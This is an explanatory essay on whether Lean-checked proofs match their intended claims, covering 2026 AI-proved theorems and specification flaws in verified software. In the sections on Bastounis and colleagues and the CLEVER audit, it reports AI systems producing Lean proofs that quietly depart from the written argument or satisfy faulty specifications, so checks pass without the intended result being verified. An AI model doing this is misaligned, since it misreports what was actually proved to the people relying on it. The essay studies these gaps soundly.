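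The general condition is simple. Let *f* be the probability, before there is a proof, that the statement is faithful, and *t* the probability that an error has made it easy to prove. Any other error makes it false. Let *s* and *q* be the prover's success rates on faithful and on easy statements. After a proof, the probability that the statement is faithful becomes *fs*/(*fs* + *tq*), which is higher than *f* exactly when

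*s* > *q* · *t*/(1 − *f*).

The fraction *t*/(1 − *f*) is the share of possible errors that make the statement easy. Suppose, as an invented example, that the statement has a 60% chance of being faithful, a 39% chance of being false and a 1% chance of being easy, and that *q* is 95%. The threshold for *s* is then about 2.4%. If the prover succeeds on half of all faithful statements of this difficulty, a proof raises the probability that the statement is faithful from 60% to 97%. If it succeeds on only 1% of them, a proof lowers that probability to 39%.

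The classification is a favourable case. Most errors in its definitions would make it false, and the system had a published proof to follow, so *s* was not tiny. A reported proof of the formal Hodge conjecture would be harder to interpret. The conjecture is an open problem, so *s* is presumably small even for a very strong prover, and the 10,000 lines of the formal version leave many places for an error that makes the statement easy to prove. It would be sensible to suspect the definitions first.

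Buzzard's argument is weakest where a definition could be too broad. The formal list might use a condition such as "is of this type" where it should name one group, and that condition might admit groups that don't belong. The theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would then be easier to prove, and the proof would not make this obvious. Inspecting the proof helps somewhat. If it never uses a hypothesis that the published argument relies on, just as the proof of the weakened extreme value theorem never used compactness, something is probably wrong. The proof's length is weaker evidence, because an easy statement can have a long proof.

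A reader could check the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups more directly, by size. According to the published classification, each sporadic group is the only simple group with its number of elements, which is 7,920 for the smallest. If Lean proved that every group satisfying one of these definitions is simple and has the right number of elements, the reader could compare 26 numbers with a printed table and would not need to read how the library constructs the groups.

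## AI-proved theorems announced in 2026 and what was checked in each

AI systems produced several proofs in 2026, including Axiom's proof of the classification. The best known came from Anthropic and OpenAI between September and November. For each proof, a reader can ask who wrote the formal statement, how many definitions it depends on, who compared it with the intended claim, and what they found.

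### A line that was already in Mathlib

For a complex number *s* whose real part is greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Only one differentiable function extends this sum to all the other complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Mathlib's version, which is equivalent to this:

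```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The hypotheses are that *s* is a zero of the zeta function, that it is not 1, and that it is not −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formula has `n + 1` because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1, where it is usually undefined. That value is about −0.98, which is not zero, so the condition excludes no zeros. In the conclusion, `s.re` is a real number, so Lean interprets `1 / 2` as one half and does not round it down to 0.

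That leaves the name `riemannZeta`. Mathlib constructs the function from others, and following the construction takes work, but a reader can skip it because Mathlib also proves these two theorems:

```
theorem zeta_eq_tsum_one_div_nat_cpow {s : ℂ} (hs : 1 < s.re) :
    riemannZeta s = ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s

theorem differentiableAt_riemannZeta {s : ℂ} (hs : s ≠ 1) :
    DifferentiableAt ℂ riemannZeta s
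```

The first theorem gives the sum for real parts above 1. The sum includes a term for *n* = 0, but this is 1/0, which Lean sets to 0. The second theorem says that the function is differentiable everywhere except possibly at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, any two functions with both properties agree everywhere except possibly at 1, which is strong evidence that the definition is correct.

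The statement came from a project to formalize the theory of zeta and related functions for Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project 16 months before Levent Alpöge released his proof, so the statement could not have been adjusted to suit the proof.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system had a one in a thousand chance of proving a faithful statement of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and a 95% chance of proving a statement that an error had made easy. If the system had written the statement itself, with a 1% chance of such an error, a successful proof would leave only about a 9% chance that the statement was faithful. If experts had already examined the statement, and the chance of such an error were one in 100,000, the same proof would leave a 99% chance that it was faithful.

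According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. Community members then put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in that file, so nobody had to read any of the proof's 17 million lines to establish what it proves.

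This kind of checking takes little effort only because it relies on earlier work. According to Sutherland's log, the challenge file and its dependencies contain 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 in the whole proof. A reader who did not trust Mathlib would have many of those 51,692 to check. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which rules out that anyone had altered the definition of the zeta function.

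### What else people checked in the Riemann proof

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks on the day of the release using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. Nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. lean4lean accepted all but five files at its usual settings, and the other five after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it contains a kind of inductive type that they do not support.

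A Claude tool ran the checks on a proof that Claude had helped to write, which is a little awkward, but the logs and the exported proof are public. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also compiled the files separately and ran Nanoda on the result.

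The accounts disagree on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement lists it among the programs that had. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that on 22 November two runs of that kernel in Sutherland's log had still not finished, though the kernel had already accepted every file separately. Somebody else may have finished a run first. Other kernels had accepted the export by then, so the disagreement matters little.

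The joint statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's library has four more main theorems, including a version for all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Con-leche matched all five theorems with the challenge file, but this shows only that the proof and the file agree. Sutherland also cautions that "GRH" (generalized Riemann hypothesis) means only the Dirichlet case here. The name often refers to a broader conjecture, which the library does not prove.

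Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* said that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming that the formal statement was the real problem. The joint statement soon confirmed this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* overstated the certainty by claiming that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug, since a wrong definition would also have passed every checker.

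A self-described physics graduate student drew wide attention on social media by claiming that the code "does not prove Riemann". The journalist Singal reported on 2 December, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, that the experts had found that everything held up. Xataka quotes Sutherland's estimate that the chance of something being wrong is roughly zero.

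The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, followed by a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it cannot award the prize before late 2028 even if the Lean check is sound.

### Fermat's Last Theorem on a borrowed computer

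Fermat's Last Theorem takes even less reading. With the missing conditions added, the false version from earlier becomes:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The theorem's statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so there is no definition like `riemannZeta` to check. Mathlib already has a version with the same meaning. The theorem was not in doubt, so the open question was whether Anthropic's 13 million lines prove it.

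Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at them. He writes on Xena that he first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. When he tried to compile it, he ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

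An independent expert has confirmed that the code compiles, but he had to use the developer's computer, and a check that few people can repeat is worth less than one that anyone can run. The Riemann proof is longer but easier for outsiders to check because Sutherland published its export. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a fast processor can download the export (7.7 gigabytes, or about 62 unpacked) and run con-leche on it in a few minutes, without building the library first.

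### 290 papers with Lean code

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Many came with Lean code, but that doesn't guarantee that those papers are right. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, including about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. His impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete and included what it had.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, without restriction. The conjecture predicts that the multiplicity of a local ring cannot decrease when the ring is extended to a larger one in a certain well-behaved way (a flat extension). Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not Lech's conjecture, though Buzzard calls it an impressive achievement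 in itself.

This code could pass every mechanical test. The statement is in a folder of challenge files for Comparator, but OpenAI supplied both the challenge and the solution, and neither contains the conjecture. Somebody has to compare the challenge file with the paper and look up the definitions to notice that the theorem is a different one. A specialist can do this for a single paper with modest effort, but checking 290 papers across many fields takes many specialists.

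Buzzard writes that nobody has done these tests systematically for many of the papers, though he has no reason to expect failures. The 38 are therefore only the mismatches that are easiest to spot, where the main theorem is absent. The remaining 252 or so may include statements with a missing condition or a misleading definition, so Lean has checked the main theorem of at most about 35% of the 722 papers.

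He says that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but his count of 290 is 40%. Perhaps one figure includes papers whose code contains no substantial theorem. The difference does not affect the overall conclusion.

OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. About 60% of the papers had no code, so if errors were unrelated to whether a paper had code, three independent errors would all fall in papers without code about one time in five. If a single mistake caused all three retractions, the chance is closer to 60%.

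### A blow-up theorem for fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid whose motion starts out smooth always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. In September OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can occur and published a paper and Lean code.

The formal statement of a result like this takes more care to read than the Riemann hypothesis. A version of it could have this shape, with invented names for the definitions:

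```
∃ u₀ f, Admissible u₀ f ∧ ¬ ∃ u p, SmoothSolution u₀ f u p
```

In words, the theorem is that for some starting velocity `u₀` and outside force `f`, both of a permitted kind, no velocity `u` and pressure `p` form a smooth solution for all time. Because the theorem is that no solution exists, a definition of a solution that is too strict makes it easier to prove. If `SmoothSolution` mistakenly required something that no function satisfies, the theorem would be true even of a fluid at rest. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's definitions have this fault, but a reader has to rule it out, for example by proving in Lean that some well-known flows count as solutions.

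The official description of the problem accepts a blow-up in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but many mathematicians care about the case without one. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a blow-up without an outside force, according to the Hindustan Times. Understanding AI calls their result stronger than OpenAI's. This suggests that OpenAI's theorem needs a force, which would help explain why mathematicians were still debating whether it settled the original question.

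The newer result also had a gap. According to its repository, a numerical certificate that the proof depends on had not yet appeared. The prize is also unsettled, and in late November the Hindustan Times still described the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven prize problems anyone had solved.

### A wrong proof that became a right one

Bastounis and colleagues accept that OpenAI's Lean code shows the formal theorem to be correct. They object that it does not show the written paper to be correct, though they do not claim the paper is wrong.

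Two elementary examples explain the difference. In the first, the theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is at least 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. The written proof factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. This is hopeless. At *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1, while the supposed factorization gives −1, which would refute the theorem. The researchers gave the theorem and this proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for the argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof, along these lines:

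```
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The model had swapped the exponents, which gives the correct factorization. Someone who read only the written proof and heard that Lean had accepted its supposed formalization would believe a false argument.

The theorem in the second example is that if *A* is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of *A*² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof changes coordinates to make *A* diagonal, so that the sum becomes the sum of the squares of *A*'s eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof instead shows that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of *A*. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), both sums are 18, the first as (2 + √5)² + (2 − √5)² and the second as 1 + 4 + 4 + 9.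 Both proofs are correct, but Lean never checked the change of coordinates.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to the usual workflow. The AI receives a faithful formal statement and a written proof, and it revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. No step compares the Lean proof with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it, and the error is likely to go unnoticed.

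### Four derivatives in the paper and five in the code

OpenAI said its repository contained formalizations of the results in its Navier–Stokes and Euler papers. Bastounis and colleagues compared two intermediate results from the Navier–Stokes paper with the nearest Lean theorems and found differences in both cases.

The first concerns functions on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined. Let *N* be the operator that differentiates in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). Given a smooth function *F* with average 0, the paper's argument requires the function φ, also with average 0, for which *N*φ = *F*, and a bound on the derivatives of φ. Both functions are sums of waves with whole-number frequencies *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂). Each coefficient of φ is, up to a constant factor, the corresponding coefficient of *F* divided by (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂.

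That divisor is never zero for a nonzero frequency, because √2 is irrational, but it can be nearly as small as 1/|*k*|. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficient at *k* is at most a constant times 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴. Dividing by the divisor can multiply this bound by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives of φ can multiply it by about |*k*|ᵐ, which leaves a constant times 1/|*k*|³. About *r* frequencies lie at distance *r* from the origin, so the sum over all frequencies behaves like the sum of *r* · 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite. The paper concludes that *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* control *m* derivatives of φ.

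The nearest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*. This leaves a factor of 1/|*k*|⁴, which is more than the sum needs to converge. The stronger assumption on *F* makes the theorem weaker, so the Lean code does not establish the bound in the paper. That bound is still true, as the short calculation above shows, and the Lean proof of blow-up does not use it. The discrepancy would matter to a referee only as a sign that the AI did not simply transcribe the paper.

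The second discrepancy goes deeper. To show that no smooth solution exists for all time, it is not enough to construct one solution that blows up, because another might not. The paper therefore proves that two solutions with the same starting data must have the same velocity. Let *w* be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. One step bounds the effect of π near the edge of a ball of radius *R*:

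- **Paper:** (*C*/*R*) · [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4) *B*^(3/4)]
- **Lean:** *C* · [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4) *B*^(3/4)]

Here *C* is a constant, *B* measures the size of *w* in the ball, and *A* measures the size of its derivatives. The last terms of the two bounds are the same, since 1/*R* times *R*^(−3/4) is *R*^(−7/4). The other terms differ, and only the Lean bound depends on *A*. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

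The arguments differ too. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that recover a fluid's pressure from its velocity. The Lean proof uses only a simpler special case, which follows easily from writing functions as sums of waves, and makes up the difference with an inequality about derivatives, which introduces *A*. This is probably because a paper can cite a hard theorem in one line, but in Lean someone has to have formalized it first, so an AI that works until Lean accepts its proof has reason to avoid needing the theorem.

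None of this affects whether the blow-up theorem is true, but it matters a good deal to a mathematician who wants to adapt the paper's pressure bound to another equation, because Lean has checked a different bound. For that use, the paper needs to go through ordinary peer review, as Bastounis and colleagues recommend.

Two examples from a long paper do not show how common such differences are. The researchers say that careful comparison by hand is slow, but when they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the same two passages, it reported them after about three minutes each. Someone could ask it the same question about every lemma, though the researchers' wording ("We are concerned that…") invites a positive answer and a person would have to check each report. The researchers also predict that OpenAI's paper on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, will have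 substantial mistranslations, but they had made only preliminary checks. OpenAI has not publicly responded to the researchers' paper, as far as is known.

### The word "existence" in Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, and in this case the dispute is about the main theorem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theories to describe forces such as the one that holds quarks together. Another prize problem asks for a proof that such a theory exists as a mathematical object and has a "mass gap", a smallest possible energy for its particles. OpenAI described its result as part of this problem. A group of physicists working with the company later released the Lean code, with a validation and an assessment.

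Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the code proves the theory's existence only in a weak sense. Physicists approximate such a theory by simpler ones on finer and finer grids. A compactness argument shows that some of these approximations approach a limit, just as part of the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … converges, but it gives little idea of what the limit is. The official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap, and Woit says that OpenAI has not done this.

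Woit is a harsh critic of the announcement, and OpenAI did say that the result covered only part of the problem. But if he has described the theorem correctly, it is weaker than the "existence" that the prize problem requires, and readers could not have learned this from the press release. Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't show who is right. Specialists can settle the disagreement by comparing the formal statement with the official description, since both are public.

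### What mathematicians learn from such a proof

A proof that nobody has understood can still be useful. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every *x* above 2,657 a standard formula estimates the number of primes up to *x* with an error below √*x* · ln *x*/(8π). There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the error there is at most about 1.1 million. Results of this kind had depended on the unproved hypothesis for decades. Using them now means combining a theorem checked in Lean with one proved only on paper, which is valid only if Mathlib's one-line definition of the hypothesis matches the hypothesis Schoenfeld assumed.

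The proof has so far taught mathematicians little about why the hypothesis, which most of them already believed, is true. Terence Tao said in a March interview, quoted by Understanding AI, that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The 17 million lines of Lean may contain one of these, but someone has to find it. James Maynard of Oxford also distinguished establishing a theorem from identifying the essential ideas in a very long formalization, according to IlSoftware.it.

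Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he understood, while Claude supplied key steps. According to Mint, he wrote that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered" the mathematics around it. In a footnote, he said that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom ENTER.CO quotes, thought the proof was very likely correct and said that no human understands it yet.

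Some mathematicians object to releasing a proof in that state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous", according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released an unfinished proof of the hypothesis on the same day, after almost twelve years of work without AI. Conrad found the draft credible and without major gaps, though Masullo said it was not fit for submission. Mathematicians are still working through its roughly 900 pages. They can learn its ideas as they read, but they cannot yet be as sure of its conclusion as they are of Alpöge's.

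Explanations may now follow proofs more quickly than they used to. Rubinstein has published a draft guide to the methods in Alpöge's proof, and Woit reports that other groups were using AI agents to write accounts of the Yang–Mills argument within hours of the code's release. Such an account is a back-translation and can also be unfaithful. A reader who finds a gap in one cannot tell at once whether the gap is only in the write-up or comes from a step the writer didn't understand, but can go back to the Lean code to find out.

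The five cases compare as follows:

| Theorem | Who wrote the formal statement | What a reader must understand | Who checked the statement | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib contributors, before the proof | One line and Mathlib's zeta function | Experts before the proof; the Lean and Mathlib communities after it, with two tools | Alpöge's theorem is identical to Mathlib's |
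| Fermat's Last Theorem | Mathlib already had a version | One line about whole numbers | Anyone can; Buzzard compiled the code | The code compiles on a very large machine |
| OpenAI's 722 papers | OpenAI | About 290 statements in many fields | Buzzard reports a count; no systematic audit | About 38 do not state the paper's main theorem |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up | OpenAI | What counts as a smooth solution and a permitted force | Mathematicians were still debating it; Bastounis and colleagues compared two lemmas | Both lemmas differ from the paper; the researchers accept the main theorem |
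| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI | What "existence" means | Physicists working with OpenAI; Woit | Woit says the official problem excludes this kind of existence |

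## The same gap in verified software

De Moura started Lean to check programs, which raise the same problem as theorems. To prove a program correct, someone writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and proves that the program meets it. The specification may not match what the user wants, just as a theorem's formal statement may not match the intended claim. Lean is also a programming language, so the program, the specification and the proof can be in one file.

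A specification usually has a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, gives the example of a program that removes the element at position *k* from an array. Positions start at 0, so the precondition is that *k* is less than the array's length. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, with everything before position *k* unchanged and everything after it moved one place to the left.

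If the author writes the precondition as "*k* is less than the length minus 1", the program may do anything when a user removes the last element. If the author instead allows *k* to equal the length, no program can meet the specification, because it would have to remove an element that does not exist. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs and complete if it accepts all of them. An unsound specification can produce a false success, and an incomplete one can produce a false failure.

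### Sorting a list

Someone who wants a sorting program might require only that the output be in increasing order. This program meets that specification:

```
def emptySort (l : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem emptySort_sorted (l : List ℕ) :
    (emptySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by simp [emptySort]
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each element is at most as large as every later one. The program always returns the empty list, which has no elements out of order. The author forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input:

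```
def SortSpec (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f l).Perm l
```

`Perm` means the two lists contain the same elements, each the same number of times. This condition is also too weak by itself, since a program that returns its input unchanged meets it. Together the two conditions determine the output, because a list of numbers has only one rearrangement in increasing order.

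`SortSpec` still leaves out running time and memory use. A program could go through the rearrangements of its input one by one until it found an increasing one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion rearrangements, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. Lean would accept a proof that this program meets `SortSpec`.

A specification for sorting records may not even determine the output. Suppose a shop has a list of orders by date and sorts it by customer. The staff probably expect each customer's orders to stay in date order, but a specification that only requires the list to be sorted by customer name allows each customer's orders to appear in any sequence.

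Some omissions are deliberate. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, wrote Rocq specifications for 164 short programming exercises and left out crashes and memory use so that the specifications would apply to any programming language. That is reasonable for an exercise, but the operator of a hospital system would need further theorems, and someone would have to recognize that they were needed.

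### From the model to the machine

In both mathematics and software, a formal statement may differ from what people intended. Verified software has a second gap, because a theorem about a program concerns a mathematical model of the program, while the user runs compiled code on a physical computer. A theorem about whole numbers has no such gap because it concerns the numbers themselves.

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range in which it could be. In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley presented a version with an argument that it was correct. To find the middle of the range, it added the two end positions and divided by 2. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that Bentley's program and the one in Java's standard library, which worked the same way, fail on very long lists. Bentley's argument was sound for integers of unlimited size, but Java's ordinary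 integers stop at 2,147,483,647. If both ends of the range are near position 1.5 billion, the computed sum is about −1.3 billion instead of 3 billion. Half of that is a negative position, and the program crashes.

The string function that Trail of Bits found in Lean had the same kind of fault, since its compiled version differed from its logical definition. To prove something in Lean about a program in another language, such as Python, people first have to translate it, either with a tool that models how the language behaves or by rewriting the program in Lean. The proof then applies to the translation, which may differ from the original.

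A verified program also depends on libraries, the operating system and hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change their value. A proof that assumes memory keeps what a program stores there does not cover this attack.

### What program proofs can show

Computer scientists argued about both gaps long before AI systems wrote proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result. They expected proofs about programs to be too long and dull for anyone to do this. They thought machine checking would help little, because a programmer who received the message "VERIFIED" would still not know how reliable the program was or within what limits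 it worked. They also argued that the step from requirements to programs has to be informal, because requirements are informal and programs are formal.

Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a vote cannot decide which. Experience has favoured Lamport on proofs, since mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis although nobody has read it through. But the 1979 argument still applies to specifications. People trust Mathlib's definitions largely because many others have read and reused them, which is the social process De Millo and his colleagues described. Most specifications, however, belong to a single program, and few people besides its developers will ever look at them.

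James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that logic alone cannot guarantee how a running program will behave, because a running program is a physical process. People can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a proof about a running program shows only what will happen if the machine behaves as the axioms assume. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform.

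Ten computer scientists replied in a letter to the journal that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, whose members did not claim to prove things about physical machines. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Specialists did know about the assumptions, but a customer who hears that a product is "verified" may not. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the British microprocessor Viper, explained more precisely in 1989 that verification relates models to one another, and that no proof can check how well those models match the designer's intention or the actual device.

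Neither Fetzer nor his critics had much evidence about how often the assumptions fail in practice.

### Bugs in verified systems

The first large study of this came in 2017. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. Each has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The team read the code, bombarded the systems with lost and duplicated network messages, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

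| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returned a whole request, and crashed on a partial one |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success for any program if the prover crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
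| Protocols that keep the servers in agreement | 0 | None |

The specification bug in IronFleet resembles the missing condition in the sorting example. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server should recognize the duplicate and ignore it. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved, from the specification alone, that a single request to a counter could leave it at any value. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this property. If so, the specification matched its writers' intent, but people who built applications on IronFleet could easily have expected it to guarantee more.

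Developers can also test a specification by switching off features, even without knowing in advance what it lacks. The team wrote a tool that disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code and checked whether the rest still passed verification. The tool needed an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing requirement, depending on the function tested.

The zero in the table is good evidence for verification, because the team looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months and mature systems without proofs have many of them. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems whose developers had put the same resources into other techniques. He is right that the study cannot show whether proofs were the best use of the effort. Three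 prototypes are also a small sample.

A test from April 2026 concerned lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written it and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. This would also be true if both functions returned their input unchanged, so the theorem does not by itself establish that the program compresses anything. Nor does it cover decompressing files that lean-zip did not compress, such as a file from an attacker. The project also includes proofs about the parts of the compression format.

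*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment in which an AI agent based on Claude was told to look for faults in a verified program. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent ran the program about 106 million times on mutated files. It found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

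One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number it can represent, the addition wrapped round to 23, so the program could write a whole file into 23 bytes of memory. Attackers often exploit errors of this kind. The release notes from Lean (2026) record a fix on 14 April.

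The clean result is only partly due to the proofs, because Lean manages memory automatically and even Lean programs without theorems avoid most memory errors. But the location of the bugs fits the 2017 study. As kirancodes.me points out, it also fits 2011 tests of the verified C compiler CompCert, which found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimization passes.

### Specifications written by people and by AI

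The studies of finished systems found few specification bugs, perhaps because experts spent years on the specifications. Such bugs have been more common in the benchmarks that test whether AI systems can write verified programs.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turned 161 programming exercises into Lean tasks. A system must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. Earlier benchmarks used machine-written specifications, some of which a program could satisfy by always returning zero. People wrote the *CLEVER* specifications by hand, taking about 25 minutes for each one and another 15 to review it. The best systems at the time completed one of the 161 tasks.

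Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, using three AI systems to look for them. They sent every finding to CLEVER's makers, who accepted them all. One faulty specification was also the example that Thakur and colleagues had used to illustrate good practice. The task is to return "true" exactly when a list *q* reads the same backwards and its sum is at most *w*:

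```
(result → List.Palindrome q) ∧
(result → List.sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ List.Palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (List.sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

The third line restates the first, and the fourth restates the second. All four only give conditions that must hold if the answer is "true", so a program that always answers "false" meets the specification. The specification also needs to require the answer "true" whenever the list passes both tests.

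Another task is to return the distinct elements of a list in increasing order, but the empty list satisfies its specification for every input. A third task's specification describes decrypting a cipher instead of encrypting it. In 48 of the 80 cases the cause was a pitfall of writing in Lean, such as a missing pair of brackets or an "and" in place of an "if … then".

The three AI systems also wrote programs and proofs for all the tasks:

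| System | Programs it proved correct | Proofs against a faulty reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 24 |

Nearly a third of each system's proofs were therefore for faulty specifications. Some of the programs may still be right, but the proofs are poor evidence of that. There was again a selection effect. Of the specifications the audit had flagged, Claude proved programs correct for 13 of the 17 whose errors probably made them weaker, compared with 21 of the other 64.

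The specifications that the AI systems wrote looked better than the reference ones. With some written guidance, Claude produced an acceptable specification for 157 of the 161 tasks, GPT-5.4 for 140 and Kimi for 123. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the systems judged this themselves and the researchers checked only Claude's judgments. In 2025, Ye and colleagues measured 52.3% for OpenAI's o3, on different tasks and with a stricter test.

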